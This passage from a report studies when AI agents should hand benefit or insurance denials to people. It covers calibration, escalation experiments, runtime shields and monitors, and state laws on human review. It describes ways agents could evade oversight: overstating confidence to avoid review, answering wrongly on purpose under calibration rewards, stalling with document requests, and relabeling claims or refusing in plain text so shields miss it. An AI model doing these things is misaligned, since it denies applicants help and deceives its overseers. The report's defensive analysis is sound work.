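| Agent must escalate | between 0.02 and 0.75 | between 0.03 and 0.30 |
| Agent may grant alone | q from 0.75 | q from 0.30 |

The limit for denying without review barely changes, but the limit for granting without review falls by more than half. At q = 0.5, granting has an average cost of 40 and a review has an average cost of 74, because a deserving applicant sent to review faces a 10% chance of a very high-cost mistake. The office should therefore respond to caseworker error mostly by letting the agent grant more requests without review. Nearly all denials that needed a review before still need one.

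A reviewer's average error rate can be misleading here, because she sees the cases that the agent found hard and may find them hard too. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that is poor at spotting a rare form of melanoma and a doctor who is even worse at it. In that case, the program should make the diagnosis despite its low confidence. They also argue that if the reviewer is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

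Mozannar and Sontag say that when reviews are free, a model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. They add that the model should ideally specialize in cases the expert handles badly, so it is a mistake to train it in isolation and compare confidence levels afterwards. An office that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can set different thresholds for different kinds of case.

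### What calibration means and why it isn't enough

This arithmetic assumes the probability is accurate. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group cases by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

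DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the agent's confidence only shifts the threshold. An agent that overstates its confidence by 10 points will pass a 98% threshold when it is 88% likely to be right. In the benefits office, it would deny without review at q = 0.12, where the expected cost is 120 and a review costs 20. If the errors vary from case to case, adjusting a single threshold cannot fully correct them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better.

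A confidence score is sometimes not a probability. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) reports on two versions of a program that chooses how to set up an agent's context. Their average "confidence" was 0.0014, but they succeeded in 64% and 58% of episodes. An office that compared this score with any sensible threshold would escalate everything. The score might still rank cases usefully, but somebody would have to convert it into a probability, by checking it against outcomes, before using it with a threshold.

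To be useful for escalation, a confidence figure must be well calibrated and also lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. An agent that is right in 95% of its cases and reports 95% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would send the caseworkers either every case or none. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), captures both properties, so it is a better measure for this purpose than calibration alone.

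Training on correctness alone tends to leave models overconfident, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to the reward of a small language model, which then received 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. On questions that require combining several documents, the calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy hardly changed (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other question sets, the new reward reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, but an average gap of 21 points is still too large for a 98% threshold.

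When an agent works in several steps, accurate confidence at each step still isn't enough for the office to judge how far to trust the final decision. Suppose an agent makes ten lookups in a case and is right about each with probability 0.95. It gets all ten right in about 60% of cases if the errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if they never coincide. A confidence of 0.95 at each step is accurate in all three situations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this limit of step-level confidence formally and then tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared late, which is when an agent proposes its decision.

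### How eight models decide when to escalate

In practice, many agents never report a probability and simply choose whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where eight models from four families draw that line. The models had to predict recorded human decisions or outcomes in four areas:

- whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan application
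- whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two movies a viewer rated more highly

A fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check. The six models tested on it escalated 68% to 100% of cases, with or without further information.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and an accuracy signal, for example that applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved 91% of the time. The model gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The tests covered 250 scenarios for each condition (such as a credit score above 700), or 50 when the model reasoned at length.

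DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the signal and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They then fitted a straight line to find the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
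| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. Some of the curves didn't fall steadily, so one number per model is a rough summary. The models weren't told what errors or reviews cost in this part of the test, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But the thresholds vary enormously, and model size doesn't explain why. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If an office replaced one model with the other under the same instructions, its handoffs could multiply or nearly stop. These models are no longer current, but offices very likely still need to measure a new model before using it.

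To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal and measured each model's escalation rate. They then found the accuracy level that had produced the same rate with the signal present. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

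An average can also hide large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A model's self-estimate doesn't predict its threshold for escalating either. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model on average, yet it was among those that escalated most readily.

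DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. They scored how often each model's choice to act or escalate matched this rule.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
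| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The smaller Qwen model used the costs only when it could reason at length. Reasoning without the costs didn't help it, because it predicted better but also escalated less. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini was wrong about one time in eight, though the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

Fine-tuning worked far better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model followed the rule in 100% of cases on almost every test, including the movie data, which it had not seen in training. Its lowest score was 98.3%.

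Without the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to predict when it was likely to be wrong. Even 84% overstates how well it did, because the test used six cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at five of them any accuracy figure between 75% and 85% leads to the same choice. At the remaining ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, accuracy was only 48% to 68%.

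The benefits office uses two of the ratios in the test, 4 for a grant and 50 for a denial. At a ratio of 50, an agent that honestly puts its accuracy at 80% should escalate every denial, and a fixed rule that sends all denials to a person would do the same without a confidence figure. Confidence becomes useful only if the office can identify denials that are at least 98% likely to be correct. To show this for one type of denial with 95% certainty, caseworkers would have to review about 150 random cases and find no mistakes. This is feasible for common types, such as income far over the limit, but not for rare ones.

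Another problem is that the loan data counts a prediction as correct when it matches the lender's decision, whether or not that decision was right. If a benefits office also judged its agent against past decisions, an agent that repeated wrongful denials would look accurate, and its confidence signal would not trigger a handoff.

### Handing over partway through

An agent could also escalate before it finishes its work. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calls this "Bayesian self-escalation" and treats it as an optimal-stopping problem, which means deciding at every step whether to stop or wait for more information. A small "junior" model writes an answer while software tracks evidence of trouble, such as how evenly the model's probability is spread over possible next words. This evidence updates an estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. If the estimate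 falls too low, a stronger "senior" model takes over.

The simplest version compares handing over now with finishing the job. It escalates when the estimate is below r − c_l/c_w + c_rem/c_w, where c_rem is the cost of the remaining steps. At the last step c_rem is zero, so the threshold is the same as in the imperfect-reviewer rule. Earlier, the threshold is higher because handing over saves the remaining work.

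But this simple version ignores the possibility that waiting for a few more words may settle the question. The full solution works backward from the last step. At each earlier step, it compares the expected loss from handing off immediately with the expected loss from continuing and choosing well later. In Shaikh's simulation, the simple version started with a threshold of 0.83. Because the junior's average success rate was 60%, the simple version escalated 62% of tasks at the first word. The full solution waited until the estimate had fallen to between 0.02 and 0.08, and used the final threshold of 0.75 only at the end. It escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% for the simple version, and got more tasks right overall (96.0% against 93.4%).

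The quality of the estimate matters more than the stopping rule. Shaikh proves that, at the simple version's threshold, a bad estimate adds at most c_w times the average gap between the estimate and the true probability to the average loss. When he made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more tasks needed help. An office that monitored only its handoff rate would have mistaken this for an improvement.

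The test on real models was small, with 257 short programming tasks, one junior model that solved 62.3% of them and one senior model that solved 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together, the models produced slightly fewer words than the junior would have alone. Waiting for the junior to finish every answer before choosing which to escalate took about 40% more output for the same accuracy. Counting words ignores the senior model's higher price per word, so the saving in money is smaller than the word count suggests. The test also didn't try the full stopping solution.

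The senior model's accuracy on tasks the junior failed matters for choosing r. It solved only 54 of those 97 tasks, or 55.7%, compared with 80.9% overall. If caseworkers are also less accurate on the cases an agent gets wrong, an office that sets its threshold by their average accuracy will overestimate how much a handoff helps.

Stopping early is less attractive when the agent hands cases to people. It saves computing time, which costs little compared with a caseworker's time, and leaves the caseworker with less information. The confidence estimate also performed best at the end of the task and barely better than chance at the start. A benefits office would usually do better to let the agent finish its search and apply the threshold just before the denial goes out.

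### The agent supplies the figure that decides whether it keeps the case

The rule has a more basic weakness when the agent reporting the confidence figure is rewarded for efficiency. In the benefits office, the agent earns 0.92 points for a denial after four minutes. If a handoff earns nothing, an agent that is 70% sure of a denial loses those points by reporting its confidence honestly. If it reports 98%, it keeps the points, and nobody reviews the case to catch the false figure. If the office instead counts a handoff as a closed case, the agent gains by understating its confidence. A handoff after one minute earns 0.98 points, more than any denial or grant that takes longer, so the agent has an incentive to send caseworkers many needless transfers.

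This can happen without deliberate deception, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward, and an agent that happens to sound surer of its denials will earn more. None of the experiments above trained an agent under such a reward, so the strength of the effect in practice is unknown.

A Brier penalty discourages overstated confidence, but it is weak when the overstatement is small, which is where it matters most. Suppose the office subtracts w times the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. For an agent whose true chance of being right is p, claiming 98% adds an expected penalty of w × (0.98 − p)². To outweigh the 0.92 points, w must be about 12 at p = 0.7 and about 144 at p = 0.9. The office also needs to know the outcomes, so it must review at least a sample of the cases the agent kept.

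A heavy penalty for miscalibrated confidence can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study rewards that combine correctness with calibration. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the Brier penalty has a weight of 2. On a hard question, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly expects 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 points. It does better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence near zero, which earns about 0, or by abstaining if the grader counts that as wrong. Tan and colleagues found this behavior in experiments with rewards that allow it, and they prove that the incentive disappears when the penalty's weight is no greater than the reward for being correct. To meet that condition in the benefits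 office and keep the agent honest at p = 0.7, the penalty's weight and the reward for being correct would both have to be at least 12 times the reward for a closed case, and speed would hardly count any more.

The office could take the figure from a separate model that isn't rewarded for closing cases. This removes the direct incentive, but that model would still judge each case from the file the agent put together. In the renewal case, that file didn't contain the pay slip.

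## Shields that block an unreviewed refusal

A shield compares each proposed action with a written rule, so it doesn't need the agent's confidence figure. If the rule covers every denial, it applies even when the agent reports 98% confidence.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Bloem and others had proposed attaching a small correcting program to a larger system in 2015. The 2017 paper adapted this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield enforces a rule and should interfere only where the agent could otherwise break it.

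To build a shield, the designer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. Breaking the rule leads to an error state. The designer also supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond. The software works out which actions would let the environment force the system into the error state, and the shield forbids only those.

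The shield therefore acts before the last moment. In one example, a water tank must stay below 100 liters, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and up to 2 liters a second can flow in. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because the valve might not close before the tank reached its limit.

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and removes forbidden actions from its options. A post-posed shield acts after the choice and either passes the action or replaces it. The post-posed version works even if the agent has finished training and has no information about the shield, so it suits an office that rents its model. Training can also penalize the agent for each intervention, which creates its own incentives. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents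 kept to the rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

### A shield for the benefits office

Suppose the office adopts the rule "no case closes without a grant or an acknowledged human ticket". In temporal logic, this is

G(close → O(grant ∨ ack)).

G means "at every step", O means "now or at some earlier step", and ack means a caseworker has accepted the ticket. "Earlier" has to mean earlier in the same request. The applicant with the misfiled pay slip already receives food benefits, so if the rule covered her whole history, her original grant would satisfy it and the agent could refuse the renewal.

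The acknowledgement must come from the ticket system, not from anything the agent writes. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which tests agents that promise what they can't deliver, counts as failures both false claims of having acted and promises that the agent could keep but doesn't back with the necessary tool call. "I've passed your case to a colleague" could be either kind of failure. Filing a ticket isn't enough, since it might go to a queue that nobody reads.

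The automaton has four states, plus the error state that the shield keeps the case out of.

| State | What the agent may do | What moves the case on |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Search, ask for documents, grant, propose a decline | A grant closes the case; a proposed decline moves it to "decline proposed" |
| Decline proposed | Add evidence, withdraw the proposal, grant | A caseworker's acknowledgement moves it to "under review"; a withdrawal reopens it; a grant closes it |
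| Under review | Add evidence, answer the caseworker's questions | The caseworker's decision, either way, closes it |
| Closed | Nothing | A new request starts a new case |

In the automaton, only the caseworker can close a case under review. This is slightly stricter than the rule, which would let the agent close the case once a caseworker accepted the ticket, even if she had not read it.

For a language-model agent, the menu is its list of tools. A preemptive shield would take "deny" and "close" off the list and leave searching, asking, granting and filing a ticket. The office would then lose the evidence that the agent was about to refuse, unless the ticket asked for a recommended decision. A post-posed shield leaves all the tools in place and intercepts the call, so the log shows the attempted refusal. Here is how it handles the renewal:

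| Step | Event | Shield's response | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches for proof of income under the new case number and finds none | Lets the search through | Open |
| 2 | The agent calls "deny: missing documents" | Files a ticket with the case record and the proposed denial instead | Decline proposed |
| 3 | The agent calls "close: resolved" | Holds the case, because nobody has acknowledged the ticket | Decline proposed |
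| 4 | A caseworker accepts the ticket | Records the acknowledgement | Under review |
| 5 | The caseworker finds the pay slip under the old number and approves the renewal | Lets the grant through and closes the case | Closed |

The denial in step 2 becomes a handoff, and the agent can't get around it in step 3 by choosing a different label.

The office should make filing a ticket the fixed replacement for a blocked refusal. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any permitted action can replace a forbidden one. They also describe a variant in which the agent ranks its actions and the shield picks the first permitted one. If the agent ranked "deny" first, "ask for another document" second and "file a ticket" third, the shield would replace the refusal with a document request, which the rule permits even though it stalls the case.

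### Why withheld help is harder to shield than harmful action

The rule against closing a case without review is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Any sequence of events that violates a safety property does so at some finite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A shield can therefore block the violating action just before it occurs, whether that is making a wrongful payment, deleting a file or closing a case without review.

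"Help eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point. No finite record can violate it. If the applicant has waited 100 days, help could still arrive on day 101. An agent that keeps asking for documents therefore never breaks this rule. It doesn't break the rule about closing cases either, because it never closes one.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) summarizes two classic results on monitoring that describe the same boundary. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only cut a run short enforces exactly the safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that monitors that can also suppress and insert actions enforce strictly more. The office's shield needs this extra power because it has to insert a ticket. But it can insert only actions that the software can carry out, which don't include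 a caseworker's decision.

A deadline turns the duty to help into a safety property. The office could add a rule that every request must lead to a grant or an acknowledged ticket within ten days:

G(request → F≤10 (grant ∨ ack)),

where F≤10 means "at some point in the next ten days". If neither has happened when the ten days are up, the record violates the rule. The shield has to act earlier than that, as with the water tank. If caseworkers take up to three days to acknowledge a ticket, it must file one by day 7.

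Alshiekh and colleagues enforced a duty of this kind in the Atari game where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, gives the similar example of an alarm that must fire within a set number of steps. It also notes that basic temporal logic can't express a limit on an error rate over a rolling window, because it lacks arithmetic. The office can therefore use a rule written in this logic to require a review in every case, but not to keep wrongful denials below 1% a month.

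Many agent tasks have a natural deadline because they end. *VIGIL* (2026), a runtime monitor for packaged agent skills, expresses some duties as conditions that must hold before the agent releases a file or other product. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks for unfinished duties when the task ends. One of its rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back later. A guard that checks one action at a time can block a write, but can't make the agent return to the file. Cases in the benefits office stay open, so an end-of-task check wouldn't catch a stalling agent there, and the office needs a deadline by date.

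If nobody has written down the duty, a monitor has to infer it from the record, and current models do this poorly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, tested whether models could identify safety steps that coding agents had left out, such as rejecting expired login sessions. They used 120 runs with an average of 2.83 missing steps and 120 runs with none. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps, and no existing model listed exactly the right set more than 10% of the time. A model trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 58%. Models did worse when the duty arose early in the run or when several were outstanding. The study covered security duties in software work, so the percentages may not carry over to benefit claims, but the benefits monitor would face a similar problem because it would have to notice that the agent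 never searched under the old case number.

### Labels and an action that is always available

The guarantee covers only declines that the software can recognize. The office's rule catches more than a check for denial codes would, because it blocks any closure without a grant, including one marked "resolved". But it accepts any grant, including a partial one. The rule also can't cover every contact, since simple questions should close without a grant. If the agent decides which contacts are claims, it can avoid the rule by labeling a claim as a question. It would be safer to decide this from the applicant's form.

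The agent can also turn someone away without calling a tool, by writing "you don't qualify, so there's no need to apply". *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which translates a conversation's messages into logical statements and checks rules over them. This could let a shield check ordinary text as well as tool calls. But if the translation misses a polite refusal, the shield will let it through even if the rule is correct.

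The shield also needs an action that is available whatever the caseworkers do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave at least one permitted action, but only if the system starts in a state from which it can keep the rule however the environment responds. Here, the environment includes the caseworkers. Without a deadline, the shield can satisfy the rule by holding the case forever, which leaves the applicant without help. If there is a deadline and no caseworker is free, only a grant satisfies both rules, so the shield would approve every waiting case, including undeserving ones. If another rule forbids a grant without proof of income, no action satisfies all the rules in some cases.

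The office therefore has to write its fallback, such as the one-month extension, into the rule and model caseworkers' response times realistically. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield counts as successful whenever the environment departs from the model. If the model has caseworkers acknowledging every ticket within three days but they take three weeks, the shield still counts as correct even though the applicant goes without food benefits.

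### Runtime rules for language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for runtime rules. Each rule names an event, some conditions and a remedy. One of the events is the agent finishing its task, which makes it possible to catch early termination. A rule for the benefits office might look like this:

```
rule @hold_unreviewed_decline
trigger
  agent_finish
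check
  !benefit_granted
  !ticket_acknowledged
enforce
  invoke_action(file_ticket)
end
```

The choice of remedy matters more for refusals than for harmful actions. AgentSpec's "stop" remedy ends the task, which is what the refusing agent was trying to do. "User inspection" asks a person to approve the next step and ends the task if the person objects, so when the next step is to finish, the task ends whether the person approves or objects. "Self-examination" sends the problem back to the same model, much as JevAct's check does. Only the remedy that calls a preset action, in this case filing a ticket, produces a handoff.

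Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe code runs and stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of those it would otherwise have finished. The researchers inspected the 333 programs that the code rules had flagged and let 58 through as harmless. That is a fairly low rate of needless stops, but every test prompt was risky, so it is weak evidence about ordinary work.

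The driving tests are the closest to a case of withheld help. In one scenario, a simulated car stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane instead of changing lanes and continuing to its destination. With the rules in force, every run complied with them. A shield can correct inaction when software can carry out the missing action, but changing lanes is much easier to specify than deciding whether someone is entitled to a benefit.

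*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and check another agent's actions against them. It identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken, with false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs. It judges an action by comparing the estimated probability of safety if the agent acts with the estimate if the agent does nothing. An agent that stalls can't fail this comparison, because doing nothing is the baseline. In live tests, Chen and colleagues measured policy compliance only on completed tasks, so agents could give up without lowering their score.

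Later systems check the order of several actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. In customer-service tests, Agent-C raised the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks solved from 66.1% to 70.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and its share of tasks solved from 71.8% to 75.2%. For open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

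One Agent-C example ends in the kind of handoff the benefits office wants. A customer who paid by card demands a refund to his PayPal account. Under the test script, he must not let the agent transfer him to a person. With Agent-C, the agent refuses the PayPal refund and transfers him anyway. Because the refusal was correct, some benchmarks might count the transfer as needless.

Soteria has the agent write a plan before it acts. Software checks the plan against the rules, and during the task a monitor blocks any call that would still break one. After a block, the plan gives the agent another way to proceed, which a block alone would not. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, He and colleagues recorded no violations.

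| Model with Soteria | Runs that followed the rules | Airline tasks solved | Retail tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 60.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 70.0% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that define compliance. He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The other columns are more relevant to withheld help. GPT-5.4-mini failed nearly two thirds of the retail tasks without breaking a rule.

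The plans probably help the strongest model. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of retail tasks, even counting runs that broke rules, compared with 90.4% with Soteria. But on 43 file and terminal tasks, its completion rate fell from 30.2% without a guard to 18.6% with Soteria. Most of the unguarded completions had broken a rule, so this may be the right tradeoff, but users still had fewer tasks completed.

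Enforcing rules on an agent's actions doesn't have to make it less helpful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before an action can raise task success by blocking actions that would have damaged the database beyond repair. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the FORGE system blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The agent still completed the task in 76.5% of those airline trials and 82.4% of those retail trials. It failed in the remaining 39 trials across both groups, though the blocked calls may not have been the cause.

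None of this shows that runtime rules catch wrongful refusals. The main experiments on AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and Soteria don't test for them, and the figures above for Agent-C and FORGE don't separate them from other failures. A wrongly refused task normally counts as unsolved, like one the agent attempted and got wrong.

Typical rules in these systems wouldn't catch such refusals. One Soteria rule requires a check that no flight has been flown before any cancellation, so an agent that refuses every cancellation satisfies it. Soteria's progress check requires that a plan be able to reach an end state, but "not permitted" is an acceptable end state, and the standard procedures guarantee that a request will be either completed or "safely denied". To catch a wrongful denial, the office would also need rules for when a request must be granted. It could write these for simple entitlements with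 a fixed formula. For other requests, requiring a human ticket is more realistic, since the shield doesn't have to determine the right answer.

### Claude's option to end a conversation

Some agents have explicit permission to stop, within limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company let two of its models end conversations in its consumer chat apps, mainly as part of exploratory work on AI welfare. This followed tests in which Claude showed a consistent aversion to harmful tasks.

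Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It "is directed not to use this ability" when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic describes this exception as an instruction to the model and mentions no separate software that enforces it. If none exists, a model that misjudged the risk could still end the conversation.

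When the AI ends a conversation, the product stops the user from sending new messages in it but lets them immediately start another, or edit and retry an earlier message. A user who is willing to try again can therefore easily reverse a mistaken ending. But no person receives the conversation, so this isn't a handoff, and someone in crisis may leave instead of trying again.

A preemptive shield could enforce the exception by removing the option to end the conversation whenever a separate classifier detected a risk of harm. Fixed code could also count the attempts at redirection, which would be fairly easy to do correctly. Detecting danger raises the labeling problem again, since the shield would fail whenever the classifier missed the signs. Even then, Claude could cut off a person in danger only if it had missed the risk too. A false alarm would force Claude to stay in an abusive conversation,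 which is what Anthropic introduced the feature to avoid.

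## Laws that require a person to review denials

A benefits office can choose whether to install a shield, but a growing number of US states forbid health insurers from denying care based on software output alone. A qualified person must decide each denial, though insurers may automate as many approvals as they like.

Most of these laws apply to prior authorization, in which a doctor needs the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, and to utilization review, the broader process of checking whether care is medically necessary. The denial itself triggers the human review, so the insurer doesn't need a monitor or a confidence score to know when a person must step in.

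Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense when wrongful denials do more harm, which is why the benefits office's agent needed higher confidence to deny than to grant. There is good reason to put this rule in a statute, because an insurer would probably choose other thresholds on its own. A wrongful approval costs the insurer money, while most of the harm from a wrongful denial falls on the patient.

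The rule also makes denials take longer. Under the benefits office's score, a four-minute denial earned 0.92 points and a grant earned 0.60. If a caseworker spends 15 minutes reviewing each denial and the score counts her time, the denial earns 0.62, barely more than the grant. If she signs after one minute, it earns 0.90. The effect on incentives therefore depends on how long the review takes, and none of the five state laws compared here sets a minimum review time.

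### Five state laws compared

The five acts, all from 2026, are Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, Georgia's *Senate Bill 444*, Iowa's *House File 2635*, Utah's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (SB 319), and Indiana's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271*. Their official texts differ considerably, though law-firm summaries tend to describe them in similar terms.

| State | Outcomes that need a person | Who must review | Independent judgment | Applies from |
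|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Denial of coverage based at least partly on medical necessity | A licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issue, who must approve the denial | Not mentioned in the review clause | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | "Adverse determination", which the act doesn't define | A human review agent or a review entity, with a clinical peer taking part | AI may not "supersede" the peer's judgment | January 1, 2027 |
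| Iowa | Denial and downgrade; AI also may not be the sole basis for a delay | A physician in the same or a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester isn't a physician | Not mentioned | July 1, 2026 for the limit on AI; January 1, 2027 for the reviewer |
| Utah | Adverse decision on clinical or medical necessity | An individual who knows the condition or consults a specialist who does | Required, with an exception when the reviewer consults a specialist | January 1, 2027 |
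| Indiana | Downcoding based on medical necessity | Any employee or contractor of the insurer, who must review the medical record | Not mentioned | July 1, 2026 |

Indiana's act differs from the others in how it treats downcoding and prior authorization. Downcoding means that an insurer changes the service code on a claim, or the payment for it, so that the doctor receives less. The patient has usually had the treatment by then, so the doctor takes the loss. Refusing prior authorization can stop a patient from getting the treatment at all, but the act requires only that an insurer disclose its use of AI to do so. Unusually, the act also covers doctors' offices, which may not let software submit a claim that no person has reviewed.

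Only the Iowa General Assembly's measure clearly covers partial approvals of care. It defines a downgrade as replacing the requested service with a lower-level one, or as moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue. Colorado's act does not define "denial of coverage", so it is unclear whether the term applies when an insurer approves six weeks of physical therapy but the doctor asked for ten.

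Iowa is also the only one of the five to address delay. AI may not be the "sole basis" for delaying a request, but the separate duty to have a physician or peer make the decision, sign the reasons and certify the reviewer's qualifications covers only denials and downgrades. No named person has to take responsibility for a delay, so an insurer could satisfy the "sole basis" rule with very little human involvement.

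Utah limits delay by giving insurers seven calendar days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. But these periods start only when the insurer has "all necessary information", so an agent that keeps asking for documents can hold a case open without missing the deadline. For urgent requests, the insurer must at least say within one business day what is missing. Insurers must also report the average and median time from the first request to the decision. These times would include any delay from repeated document requests, but the reporting requirement expires in July 2029.

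Most of the review duties also leave out denials for missing paperwork, which matters for the case of the misfiled pay slip. Colorado, Utah and Indiana require a person only when the decision concerns medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition calls for the treatment. Under similar wording, the benefits office's agent could have denied the renewal without any caseworker seeing it. Iowa's reviewer duty has no such limit in its own text and covers any denied or downgraded request for prior authorization. Utah insurers must report how many requests they denied because of incomplete information, so the regulator could at least notice if that number jumped after an insurer installed an AI system.

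The required reviewer ranges from a specialist to any employee, depending on the law. Iowa requires a physician who practices in the same or a similar specialty as the doctor who made the request and who knows how to treat the condition. That physician cannot also review the appeal. But Iowa's definition also requires the physician to be an employee or contractor of the utilization review organization, so even a highly qualified reviewer works for the organization whose denial she signs.

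In Georgia, a clinical peer has to "participate" in the review, a weaker requirement than having to make the decision. *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that a 2021 state law already required a clinical peer, defined as a provider licensed in a relevant specialty, to review denials. The 2026 act mainly clarifies that insurers can't avoid that review by using AI, and that the software may not override the peer.

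Only Utah requires independent medical judgment in so many words. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes this as a general requirement, but the official text exempts a reviewer who lacks knowledge of the condition and consults a specialist. Even that reviewer may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, and "any other source" is broad enough to include software. Colorado's legislature declared that AI shouldn't "materially influence" denials without meaningful human oversight, yet the binding clause bars only a denial issued "solely" on AI output without human review and approval. A clinician who approves nearly every denial the software drafts would seem to satisfy that clause. (Reviewers do tend to go along with software, which is a separate problem from what the law requires of them.)

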